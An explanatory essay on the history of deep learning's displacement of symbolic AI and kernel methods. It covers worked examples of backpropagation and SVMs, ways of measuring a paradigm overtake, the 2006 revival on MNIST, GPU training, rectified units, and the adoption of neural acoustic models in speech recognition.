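# How deep learning overtook symbolic AI and kernel methods, and what the episode shows about changes of paradigm

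## What neural networks overtook, and how to measure an overtake

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which researchers train neural networks, models made of many layers of simple weighted units, on large numbers of examples. In 2006 few AI researchers worked on it. By 2015 it was the leading method in speech and image recognition, and soon after in machine translation. The methods it replaced had mostly relied on features that researchers designed by hand, which were measurements of an image, a sound or a text that a simpler statistical model used to reach a decision. People who argue about whether some future method could displace today's AI often cite the episode, but they draw different lessons from it, partly because "overtook" can refer to several events decades apart.

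### Rules, networks and kernels

Symbolic AI covers programs that reason with explicit rules, logic or search over symbols that people write. Its best-known commercial products were the expert systems of the 1980s. An early model for them was MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infectious blood diseases. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between symbolic and neural approaches, reports that MYCIN held 600 rules of the form IF … THEN. The builders of such systems had to write every rule in advance, and they kept the rules apart from the "inference engine", the part of the program that decides which rule to apply and when. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a rule linking excess bilirubin to high pallor. When a patient looks unusually pale, the program finds the rule that mentions pallor and proposes excess bilirubin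 as the cause.

Researchers train a neural network instead of writing rules of this kind for it. They supply pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network's output is wrong (Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function.

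Backpropagation is the standard way of working out how much each weight contributed to an error. For example, a simple network might be a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output. If the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, the hidden unit receives a sum of 1. Its non-linear function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its value is 1. If the second weight is 3, the output is 3. If the correct answer is 1 and the error is defined as half the squared difference, the error is 2.

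- The slope of the error with respect to the output is 3 − 1 = 2, and with respect to the second weight it is 2 × 1 = 2.
- Carrying the output's slope back through the second weight gives 2 × 3 = 6 at the hidden unit, and so 6 × 2 = 12 for the first weight.
- Moving each weight against its slope by a hundredth of that amount changes 3 to 2.98 and 0.5 to 0.38. The output falls to about 2.26 and the error to about 0.8.

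A real network repeats this over many examples and, in larger networks, millions of weights. The procedure is useful because it can train hidden layers. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer of trainable weights cannot compute even "one or the other, but not both". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with extra layers, which can compute it. Others had found the algorithm earlier, but the 1986 version caught on. In a network trained on images, the first layer often comes to respond to edges and later layers to corners and more complex shapes, although no one has programmed the layers to detect these features.

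Kernel methods classify a new case by comparing it with known ones. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives a number for how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width σ controls. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, start from a very simple classifier that compares the average similarity of a new input to the examples of each class. The support vector machine (SVM), the most widely used kernel method, is closely related, but it chooses how much each example should count. Its decision function is

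f(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

where the xᵢ are the training examples, yᵢ is the label of each (+1 or −1), and training sets the weights aᵢ, which are never negative, and the constant b. The machine assigns x to the class +1 if f(x) is positive. Suppose there are two training examples on a line, one at 0 with the label −1 and one at 2 with the label +1, and that σ is 1. By symmetry both receive the same weight a, and b is zero. For a new point at 1.5, the kernel gives 0.88 with the example at 2 and 0.32 with the example at 0, so f(1.5) = 0.56a, which is positive, and the point joins the class +1.

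Training never changes k itself, which is why people call the kernel fixed. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) states formally that each kernel has a fixed feature map Φ, which turns an input into a list of features (possibly an infinite one), and that k(x, x′) is the dot product of the lists for x and x′. Researchers can try several values of σ, or build new kernels by adding and multiplying old ones, but the training examples don't change the features as they would in the hidden layers of a neural network. With photographs, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives a high value only when two pictures match almost point for point, so it may treat a cat a few centimetres further to the left as a different thing. Researchers therefore designed better features by hand and gave those to the SVM. Neural networks needed less of this, and in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*,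 LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) were already using them to classify handwritten characters with minimal preprocessing.

SVMs did well on small datasets, and their training problem is convex, so any minimum the algorithm finds is the best one there is, whereas backpropagation may settle in a poor local minimum. But kernel methods used a table of similarities between all pairs of examples, and its size grows with the square of the number of examples.

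### Two successions

Accounts that set deep learning directly against symbolic AI leave out the machine learning that came between them. Expert systems stalled because knowledge was hard to get out of experts. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes collaborations that took years or even decades, and rules that made sense alone but gave unexpected results alongside many others. From the late 1980s, as data became more plentiful, researchers turned to algorithms that found the relationships in the data by minimising prediction error. The manual work mostly moved to describing the inputs. Before a diagnostic program could use a scan, for example, somebody had to describe the image in terms such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver".

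In language processing, this turn to statistics was largely over before deep learning began. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in the field, who described a "statistical revolution" in which statistical models displaced rule-based work. Benchmarks became more important along with it in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammar, had appeared in 1993, and groups began to compete for the best score on it. Machine learning more broadly had also adopted shared benchmarks. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, put a set of datasets online, and how their reuse as benchmarks became central to applied work for decades.

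Symbolic AI did not dominate computer vision either. One researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled the 2012 workshop where the makers of AlexNet, the neural network that won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest, presented their result. He said the vision researchers AlexNet had beaten "weren't exactly formal logic people". They wanted to understand and justify each feature they used, and had spent about ten years refining those features.

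The methods that deep learning beat in perception and language mostly combined hand-designed features with SVMs, mixture models (which describe data as a blend of several simple distributions) or something similar. Symbolic AI had lost most of that ground a decade or more earlier. The main exceptions are Go and chess, where programs built around search still led. This history affects how large a change the episode was. A group that moved from SVMs to neural networks had to give up a model and much of its work on features, but it could keep its datasets, its measures of success and the idea of fitting a model to examples, whereas a group that had spent the 1980s writing rules could have kept very little.

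### When were neural networks marginal?

Citation data seem at first to contradict any account of a sudden reversal after 2006. In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues built two corpora from Web of Science, an index of publications from across the sciences. The symbolic corpus contains 65,522 publications, found with terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover", "minimax" and "prolog". The corpus for connectionist work, an older name for the neural approach, contains 106,278, found with terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron" and "deep learning". They compared the number of cited publications in each corpus from 1935 to 2005, adjusted for the size of the whole index. Symbolic work leads from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work is clearly ahead from the mid-1990s.

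Yet neural networks were just then becoming hard to publish in the places that mattered most to machine-learning researchers. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that the networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had since fallen out of favour. NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine-learning conference, had begun in 1987 as a meeting on neural networks. In 2000, they reported, its organisers remarked that the term "neural networks" in a title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while "support vector machines" was positively correlated. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who counted himself among the sceptics until 2012, later remembered the correlation as an inside joke. According to Cardon and colleagues, NIPS turned down the deep-learning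 group's papers in 2007, and the group drove participants to a Vancouver hotel for its own meeting.

The correlation is weak evidence of prejudice, since the papers with "neural networks" in the title may have been worse. The interviews are limited evidence too. There were only three, all with French researchers who took part in the revival, and people whose side won may remember their years out of favor as harsher than they were. But Simard and colleagues were writing well before neural networks prevailed. They also reported using a neural network to reach the lowest error they knew of on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so poor results alone do not explain why neural networks were unpopular.

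The citation counts and the rejections are compatible because they concern different populations. The Web of Science search did not filter by discipline, so a hydrologist who forecast river levels with a small "artificial neural network" adds to the connectionist corpus just as a NIPS author does. Such applied papers could multiply while the leading venues favoured other methods. Neither set of search terms includes "support vector machine" or "kernel", so the comparison cannot show how neural networks stood against kernel methods, which had displaced them in machine learning. The years on the graph may also be those in which the cited works appeared, as its start in 1935 suggests. If so, papers from the boom after 2012 that cite work from the 1990s raise the connectionist count for the 1990s.

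### Measuring an overtake

Neural networks overtook an incumbent method when they beat it on the field's own benchmark. Such results are a better marker than citations. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalled a lot of stigma around deep learning and thought it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds.

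Benchmarks are not neutral, however. Dotan and Milli (2019) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that the ImageNet result not only favoured deep learning but also led researchers to judge methods where data and computing power are abundant, which is where deep networks do best. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises work by Koch and Peterson, who attribute the rapid fading of SVMs, boosting and Bayesian networks after the boom of about 2014 partly to the narrowness of the benchmarks. This objection seems stronger against the later spread of deep learning than against the overtake itself. ImageNet came from within computer vision, and the field's own methods had led on it before a network won, so it is hard to argue that anyone chose the test to suit neural networks. It is a separate question whether methods that need few examples deserved to lose so much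 attention afterwards.

Three measures make the fields comparable. The jump in years of earlier trend comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which a research project on the future of AI drew up for technologies in general:

jump = (new level − previous level) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years since the previous level)

In the project's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. Because the measure subtracts the years elapsed, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once has a jump of zero. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in its 2020 revision, lists ten events with a robust jump of more than a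 century on at least one metric, and 53 with smaller or less robust jumps. The researchers looked for abrupt cases, so these counts are not base rates.

The formula's weak point is the earlier trend, which AI Impacts leaves to the researcher's judgement. Suppose the error on a benchmark falls from 30% to 28% in one year and to 20% in the next. At 2 points a year, the 8-point drop would have taken four years instead of one, so the jump is three years. If older results suggest that 1 point a year was normal, the jump is seven years. Many AI benchmarks had run for only a few years when neural networks arrived, so such estimates need wide margins of error.

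Adoption lag is the time from the first overtaking result to general use. General use can mean either that most competitors on the benchmark use the new method or that companies put it into products. The two lags can differ by years, so a figure means little unless readers know which one it measures.

The third measure, the division of credit, is how much of a gain came from compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), from data and from new techniques. Ideally one would change each in turn and hold the others fixed, but they interact. Dotan and Milli sketch two methods, one better with little data and the other better with a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method scores 70% on a small dataset and 75% on a large one, while the new method scores 65% and 90%. The total gain is 20 points. If the data grows first, the extra data adds 5 points and the new method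 adds 15. If the method changes first, the score falls by 5 points and the extra data then adds 25. Both calculations are correct, and no further experiment will show which one to use.

In real cases, the causes of an improvement can be even harder to separate. Simard and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST and got 1.1% error, compared with 1.6% for a network of much the same design from the 1990s. They suggested that the improvement might have come from computers about thirty times faster, which allowed many more passes through the data, or from a different error function, which trained faster, but they did not separate the two effects. After an overtake, causation also begins to run in the other direction, because, as Dotan and Milli point out, researchers and companies that have committed themselves to a method then collect the data and build the chips and software it needs.

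### Where to start the clock

How long neural networks took to overtake rival methods in image recognition depends heavily on the starting date. If AlexNet's 2012 result is the end point, the overtake took 26 years from the backpropagation paper of 1986. It took six years from 2006, when, according to Cardon and colleagues, Hinton coined the term "deep learning", and three from 2009, when the ImageNet dataset appeared and a group reported training networks up to 70 times faster on graphics processors. Starting the count in 2012 measures only how long the rival methods took to fade afterwards, which was about two years if Koch and Peterson have the timing right.

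There is a case for starting in 1986. According to the same French interviewee, Fei-Fei Li, the creator of ImageNet, asked Yann LeCun at the 2012 workshop whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same. That is an exaggeration, since many researchers consider a later change in the non-linear function essential to the revival, as Dotan and Milli note, and nobody in the 1980s could have trained a network of AlexNet's size. The year 1986 is not a natural beginning either, since Olazaran treats that decade's work as reopening a controversy that had closed against neural networks in the late 1960s.

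The right starting date depends on what the precedent is used for. Counting from 1986 shows how long a workable idea can go without adequate data and machines. To measure how much warning the incumbents had, it is probably better to start in 2006 or 2009, when a small group was already arguing its case in public and the means to test it were becoming available. Measuring how fast a field changes after a convincing result requires counting from the date of that result, which differs between speech, images and translation.

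## Handwritten digits: the revival of deep networks from 2006

Researchers often date the revival of deep networks to a 2006 result on handwritten digits, although neural networks had read digits well since the 1990s. The benchmark was MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so one misread test digit adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the error rate. Yann LeCun's group had already applied convolutional networks to it. Each unit in such a network takes input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights to every patch, so it can detect a pen stroke wherever it appears. Banks began processing cheques with LeCun's technology in the mid-1990s. At one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught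 almost everyone by surprise*.

Sharing weights keeps their number small, so LeCun's 1998 network had only 60,000 weights across seven layers. Researchers had much less success with deep networks that did not share weights, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer.

### Why deep networks were hard to train

At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit's non-linear function. Many networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than a quarter. If the weights are about 1, passing back through five layers shrinks the signal to at most (1/4)⁵, or about a thousandth, of its original size, so the early layers barely learn. Sepp Hochreiter described this problem, the vanishing gradient, in 1991. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) still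 gave it as a reason why so few people had tried large deep networks.

The other worry was local minima, settings of the weights where any small change increases the error, even though much better settings exist elsewhere. In a 2007 chapter quoted on a Simon Fraser University course page, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio wrote that training from random weights often seemed to get trapped in poor local minima or on plateaus. Bengio later called the problem a myth. He wrote in *Springtime for AI* (Scientific American, 2016) that in a large enough network, most local minima are almost as good as the best solution.

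In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow and Vinyals (2015) measured the error of several modern networks along a straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones, and found no significant obstacle. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since nobody can draw the line until training has succeeded. There is also no general guarantee, because *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) constructs datasets on which strongly suboptimal minima occur. The fear of poor local minima seems to have been mostly mistaken for large networks on real data, but the networks of the time did train badly, and the 2006 method was a response to that.

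### Training one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, avoided sending an error signal through many untrained layers by training the layers separately. Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has a layer of visible units, which hold the input, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but there are no connections within a layer. Each hidden unit turns on at random, with probability

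P(hⱼ = 1 | x) = σ(bⱼ + Σ xᵢwᵢⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between that pixel and hidden unit j, and bⱼ is a constant. The same weights also work in reverse, so the machine can redraw an image from its hidden units. Training makes the redrawn images resemble the real ones, which requires no labels. The usual rule, contrastive divergence, changes each weight by

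Δwᵢⱼ = η(⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩real − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩redrawn)

where ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩ is how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together and η is the size of the step. For example, if they are on together in 60% of cases with real images and 40% with redrawn ones, and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.02.

Hinton's group stacked three of these machines into what they called a deep belief network:

1. They trained the first RBM on the 784 pixels of each image, with 500 hidden units, and froze its weights.
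2. They ran the images through it and used the activity of its hidden units as the training data for a second RBM, also with 500 hidden units.
3. They trained a third RBM, with 2,000 hidden units, on the output of the second. Only here did they add the correct label, as ten extra inputs.
4. They adjusted all the weights together in 300 further passes through the data. For this fine-tuning they used an "up-down" algorithm, which alternately improves the weights that generate images and those that recognise them. Later groups generally fine-tuned with backpropagation.

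The error was 2.49% before fine-tuning and 1.39% after it. It fell to 1.25% after further training on all 60,000 images instead of 44,000. The whole process took about a week.

Hinton and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for stacking layers. Under certain conditions, adding a layer can't lower a bound on the probability that the model gives to the training data. They acknowledged that contrastive divergence, which they used for speed, voids this guarantee. A simpler argument is that an image carries much more information than its label, which holds at most 3.3 bits when there are ten digits. Learning to model the images can therefore constrain far more weights than learning to predict the labels can.

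### A lead of fifteen digits

The best comparable SVM had an error of 1.4%, so the new network made 125 mistakes where the SVM made 140. If the two sets of mistakes were independent, a gap of about 16 could easily arise by chance. The network's own error varied by more than that during another six weeks of training, fluctuating between 1.12% and 1.31%.

The comparison also applied only to a restricted version of the task, in which a method may not use the fact that some pixels are neighbours, so it must do equally well if the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way. This is a reasonable way to compare general learning algorithms, and Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) presented the result in conference slides as beating the state of the art on "knowledge-free MNIST". But anyone who wanted to read digits in practice would use how the pixels are arranged, and the methods that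 did so performed much better.

| Year | Method | Use of image geometry | Errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Convolutional network | Shared weights, distorted training images | 80 |
| 2002 | SVM | None | 140 |
| 2002 | SVM | Straightened and shifted images | 56 |
| 2003 | Convolutional network | Shared weights, distorted training images | 40 |
| 2006 | Deep belief network | None | 125 |
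| 2006 | Convolutional network with layer-by-layer pretraining | Shared weights, distorted training images | 39 |
| 2010 | Large plain network | Distorted training images | 35 |

On the full task, a neural network trained by ordinary backpropagation had already retaken the lead from SVMs in 2003, when few people were paying attention. The 2006 paper was therefore not what put neural networks back ahead. A sceptic could accept all the paper's results and still conclude that layer-by-layer training was a slow way to get fifteen more digits right on a small problem that other methods had nearly solved.

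Later work strengthened the case somewhat. Cireşan and colleagues report that a larger pretrained network reached a 1% error rate in 2007 without using geometry. It misclassified 40 fewer digits than the SVM, a gap that is harder to put down to luck. But neural networks stayed out of favour. Bengio recalled in Scientific American that it was difficult to persuade even graduate students to work on them, and Understanding AI's writer came away from an AI course at Princeton in autumn 2008 thinking they had become a backwater.

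### Graphics processors and plain backpropagation

Hinton and colleagues had suggested that much bigger networks might be necessary to match human shape recognition, but training them took too long. Each update of the weights depends on the one before, so researchers could not simply divide the examples among many computers. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, instead split up the arithmetic inside each update. Most of it is matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor (GPU) can spread over hundreds of small cores. The main obstacle was moving data on and off the GPU. When they multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the calculation took only 0.5% of the total time. They therefore kept the weights permanently in the GPU's memory and transferred the training examples in large batches.

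Training an RBM with 45 million weights on a million examples took about 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on a dual-core processor. The GPU was 12 to 72 times faster, depending on the RBM's size, and the largest models gained most. Networks of overlapping image patches, which need many small multiplications, trained only about ten times faster. Raina and colleagues estimated that training a deep belief network with 100 million weights would now take around a day instead of several weeks. The published deep belief networks they listed had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights.

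They had built this for pretraining, but the same hardware soon made it possible to test whether pretraining was necessary. Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had simply trained a very large plain network on MNIST. They used ordinary backpropagation and a single graphics card, the same model that Raina's group had used. Before every pass through the data, they slightly rotated, stretched and warped all the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network, with five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, made 35 errors. Its second guess was right for 30 of those.

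Training took 114.5 hours. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so without it the same run might have taken around six months. The group concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment partly supports this. Simard's group had used the same kind of distortion in 2003 and reached 0.70% with a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 units, so much of the fall to 0.35% probably came from size and training time. But the distortions build in knowledge of what a digit can look like, so the 0.35% should be compared with the 0.39% of the pretrained convolutional network, which misread four more test digits, rather than with the 1.25% of 2006. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports that groups of networks like the one that reached 0.35%,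 each trained on differently processed images, beat all earlier published methods.

MNIST is a poor benchmark for measuring how abrupt the change was. Between 2003 and 2006, the lowest number of misclassified digits fell by one, and at that rate the 2010 result came eight years early. If the earlier trend is measured from 1998 instead, the rate is about five digits a year, and the 2010 result came about three years late. By then, too few errors were left for a better method to show a large gain.

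### Better starting weights and rectified units

Meanwhile, Bengio's group in Montreal was investigating why plain deep networks trained so badly. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) recorded what each layer did during training. In networks of sigmoid units, the last hidden layer's outputs quickly went to zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat and sends back almost no error signal. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 training passes, but one with five never did.

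They traced part of the trouble to the random weights with which training begins. If a layer has n inputs, and its weights have variance V, the variance of the signal changes by a factor of about nV as it passes through. The common practice was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes nV equal to one third. After five layers of equal size the variance has shrunk 243 times, and the typical signal about 16 times. Keeping the variance steady in the forward direction requires V = 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, and keeping it steady in the backward direction requires the same with the number of outputs. Glorot and Bengio compromised with

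V = 2 / (number of inputs + number of outputs)

For layers of 1,000 units, this means drawing weights between about −0.055 and 0.055 instead of −0.032 and 0.032. The change cut the error of a network with five hidden layers from 27.15% to 15.60% on a set of artificial shapes, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST. Glorot and Bengio reported that it closed much of the gap with pretrained networks. Cireşan and colleagues had drawn their weights between −0.05 and 0.05, close to what the formula gives for most of their hidden layers. This may be one reason plain backpropagation worked for them, in addition to the hardware they credited.

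The other change was to the unit itself. A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, x), as the hidden unit did in the earlier worked example of backpropagation. Its slope is 1 whenever it is on, so the error signal passes through active units without the repeated shrinking that sigmoids cause. The function was not new. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, cite its use in models of recurrent networks in the 1990s, and Nair and Hinton had tried it in 2010 inside RBMs, as an improvement to pretraining. Glorot's group trained networks of three hidden layers with and without pretraining. With rectified units the errors were:

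| Dataset | Training images | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% |
| NORB toys | 233,172 | 16.46% | 16.40% |
| NISTP distorted characters | 81.9 million | 32.86% | 32.64% |

When they used the hyperbolic tangent, an older S-shaped function, pretraining lowered the error on all four datasets. With rectified units, it helped only on the two smaller ones. They also varied the number of labelled images from NORB and found that pretraining helped greatly when few images were labelled and made no difference when all of them were.

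### Picking the right idea early

By 2012 researchers had mostly dropped layer-by-layer pretraining for tasks with plenty of labels. Speech recognition groups had used it in their first successful systems, but AlexNet did not. Someone who backed Hinton's group in 2007 would have correctly predicted that deep networks would succeed, but wrongly expected them to depend on pretraining.

Careful experiments would not necessarily have corrected the mistake. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio could still cite evidence that pretraining gave a substantial improvement, which did not vanish as the number of training examples grew. A year later, the improvement did vanish in networks that used a different unit. Both findings can be right, because removing one component shows only how much it contributes alongside the others in use at the time. The table of MNIST results contained a hint that pretraining was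 unnecessary, since the best convolutional networks with and without it differed by one misclassified digit, but few people would have based a research programme on that comparison.

A University of Toronto report on Hinton's 2024 Nobel lecture describes RBMs, the basis of the 2006 method, as pivotal in training deep networks, and historically this seems fair. They gave a small group a reason to keep working on deep networks, and that group then produced the rectified units and much of the analysis that made RBMs unnecessary. Someone trying to forecast a change of method may therefore do better to bet on the broad direction of a research programme than on the technique its members are most excited about.

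Pretraining came back later, most prominently in language models. Researchers now train the whole network at once to predict words in unlabelled text, without RBMs, and then adapt it to particular tasks. Glorot and colleagues had already seen how much unlabelled text could help. They had 10,000 restaurant reviews with star ratings and 300,000 without. Pretraining on all of them cut the typical error in predicting the rating to 0.746 stars, compared with at best 0.833 for the same network without pretraining.

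## Speech recognition: from laboratory result to products, 2009 to 2012

While other researchers were still working on MNIST, Hinton and his students in Toronto tried pretrained deep networks on speech. Large companies already had speech recognition products in use, and their research groups had spent decades improving the existing method. Even so, Microsoft and Google both had neural recognisers in products by August 2012, two months before the AlexNet result was presented.

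### The incumbent recogniser

A typical recogniser of 2009 divided a recording into slices 25 milliseconds long, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds, and summarised each one in 39 numbers. Thirteen of the numbers described the sound in the slice, and the other 26 described how those thirteen were changing. Researchers had designed these features by hand to discard information that does not help tell speech sounds apart.

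A hidden Markov model (HMM) handled the order of the sounds. It represented each phone (a basic speech sound, such as the "f" in "fish") as a short chain of states, often three, with fixed probabilities of staying in a state or moving to the next. Phones change with the sounds around them, so large systems had a separate chain for each phone in each combination of neighbours, then merged similar states, which left hundreds or thousands of context-dependent states.

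For each state q, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) gave the likelihood of the features x of a slice, as a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves:

p(x | q) = Σ cₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

where cₖ is the weight of curve k, μₖ is its centre and Σₖ its spread. The decoder, the part of the program that searches for the best transcript, then looked for the words w with the highest value of

p(w) × ∏ a(qₜ₋₁, qₜ) p(xₜ | qₜ)

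Here p(w) is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the words, a(qₜ₋₁, qₜ) is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and the product runs over all the slices.

The hidden Markov model assumes that each state depends only on the one before it, and that the slices of speech are independent of one another once the states are known. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), called these assumptions unrealistic but noted that they keep the search manageable even with large amounts of speech. Gaussian mixtures had a different weakness, which Hinton, Deng and colleagues illustrated in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) with points that lie close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable model can describe these points with a few parameters, while a mixture may need a very large number of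 small Gaussians to cover the surface. They thought speech was similar, because a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things.

### Replacing one part

The new systems kept the HMM, the language model and the decoder, and used a neural network in place of the Gaussian mixtures. The difficulty is that a network trained to classify slices gives p(q | x), the probability of a state given the audio, whereas the decoder needs p(x | q). The researchers proceeded as follows:

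1. They ran an existing GMM system over transcribed recordings to label every slice with a state.
2. They trained the network to predict the label of a slice from its features and those of its neighbours, typically five on each side.
3. They divided each output p(q | x) by p(q), the share of training slices with that label. By Bayes' rule, p(x | q) = p(q | x) p(x) / p(q), and p(x) is the same for every candidate transcript, so it can't affect which one wins.
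4. They passed the results to the decoder as if they had come from the Gaussian mixtures.

Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and the start of an "f" 0.3. If silence makes up 40% of the training slices and the start of an "f" 1%, the scores are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and 0.3 / 0.01 = 30. The audio fits the "f" twenty times better, and silence had the higher probability only because it is so common. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, found the division very important when the training recordings contained long silences. They wrote that the whole change required "only minimal modifications" to an existing system.

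Researchers had built hybrids of neural networks and HMMs since the late 1980s, and according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), they had already worked out much of the design of the later systems. But those early networks generally had one hidden layer, and they did not beat Gaussian mixtures by enough to displace them. Their main practical use was to supply extra features for the mixtures. The ease of replacing the mixtures with a neural network therefore can't by itself explain why speech groups switched after 2009, since they could have made the same replacement twenty years earlier.

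### From TIMIT to Bing

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used TIMIT, a small standard set of recorded sentences, and measured the percentage of phones (speech sounds) that a system gets wrong. They trained on 462 speakers and tested on 24 others. Their best network had an error of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. On a graphics processor, each pass of backpropagation through the data took about 13 minutes, which made the experiments practical.

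This was a narrow lead on an easy test, and Gaussian mixtures were improving too. Hinton and colleagues list a well-tuned GMM system at 21.7% error, ahead of a six-layer network that used the same type of features and reached 22.4%. By then, Dahl and three co-authors had reached 20.5% with a more elaborate form of pretraining, reported in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010). But gains on TIMIT often failed to carry over to larger tasks, so a speech group in 2010 had good reason to wait before switching to neural networks.

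Microsoft Research followed up the Toronto result without delay. The Toronto network had narrowly beaten the hidden trajectory model, among other systems, which Li Deng, Dong Yu and Alex Acero had developed at Microsoft. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recalled in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that when Microsoft compared the two systems, it found that they made very different mistakes. This suggested that the network had strengths of its own and was one motive for continuing.

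George Dahl, an intern from Toronto, and the Microsoft group tried a network on Bing voice search, which let people look up businesses by speaking into their phones. They trained it on 24 hours of recordings with background noise, accents and hesitations, and counted a query as correct only if every word was right. The network got 69.6% of the test queries right, compared with 63.8% for the best GMM system trained on the same recordings.

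More data had helped the old method much less. A GMM system trained on 24 hours of speech scored 60.4%, and one trained by the same procedure on 2,100 hours, almost 90 times as much, scored 62.9%. The comparison slightly understates the value of data, because about a tenth of the transcripts in the larger set were wrong.

The group also measured how much several of its choices mattered, using a separate set of queries on which the best GMM system scored 65.5%:

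| Network | Queries correct |
|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, predicting states that ignore neighbouring phones | 64.2% |
| One hidden layer, predicting context-dependent states, no pretraining | 68.0% |
| Five hidden layers, context-dependent states, pretraining | 70.3% |
| The same, with better labels and adjusted HMM probabilities | 71.8% |

A deep, pretrained network did worse than the Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) when it predicted the simpler states, but a network with one hidden layer did better than them when it predicted the context-dependent states, which speech researchers had devised for the older systems. The better labels came first from a stronger GMM system and then from the network itself. A good part of the gain on Bing seems to have come from combining neural networks with the work done for the older systems, and depth seems to have added about two more points.

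### Switchboard

Bing's recordings belonged to Microsoft, so outsiders couldn't check the result. Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, was public and much harder than TIMIT. The usual measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the word error rate on Switchboard from 27.4% to 18.5%. They trained on 309 hours of speech and, according to Hinton and colleagues, used the Bing method unchanged.

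Depth mattered more here. A network with one hidden layer that saw a single slice at a time had an error of 29.4%, worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding five neighbouring slices on each side lowered the error to 25.7%. Spreading the same number of weights over seven hidden layers lowered it to 19.6%, and most of the remaining improvement came from relabelling the training data. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) likewise reports that deep networks consistently beat shallow ones of equal size on Switchboard, provided each layer was wide enough. Pretraining contributed less than one point.

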